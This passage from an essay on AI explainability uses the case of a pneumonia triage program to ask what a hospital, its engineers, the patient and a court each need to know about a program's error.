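The difference makes some sense. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, and a later examination can often show whether the program got it right. But a bank and a rejected applicant want different things, and nobody finds out whether she would have repaid the loan.

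### What each purpose requires

Suppose a hospital's program advises sending a woman with pneumonia home, and she nearly dies.

Before using the program to predict who was in danger, the hospital needed results from a trial that counted deaths, and a reason to think its own patients were like those in the trial. The second requires some causal knowledge of the disease and of how hospitals treat it, but neither requires an explanation of the program's individual outputs.

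The engineers need to know what caused the error to be able to correct the program, but they could withdraw it without an explanation. They can test a suspected cause by changing it and seeing whether the advice changes. If they only add her case to the training data, the program may still fail on similar cases, as the retrained Go programs did.

The woman herself may want to contest the advice. To do that, she needs to know which facts about her determined it, whether they were correct, and what would have led to a different answer. A diagram of the network would not help her, and a clear but false explanation would be worse than no explanation.

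A court deciding who was to blame needs an explanation of what people did and what they knew. It would ask who chose the program, whether they had read the clinical trial, and whether a nurse had already reported a similar case. Sometimes this requires looking inside the software, as with Volkswagen, whose code for recognising emissions tests was evidence of deliberate cheating. But the commission on the *Challenger* disaster could fault the decision to launch even though nobody had fully explained how the O-rings eroded.
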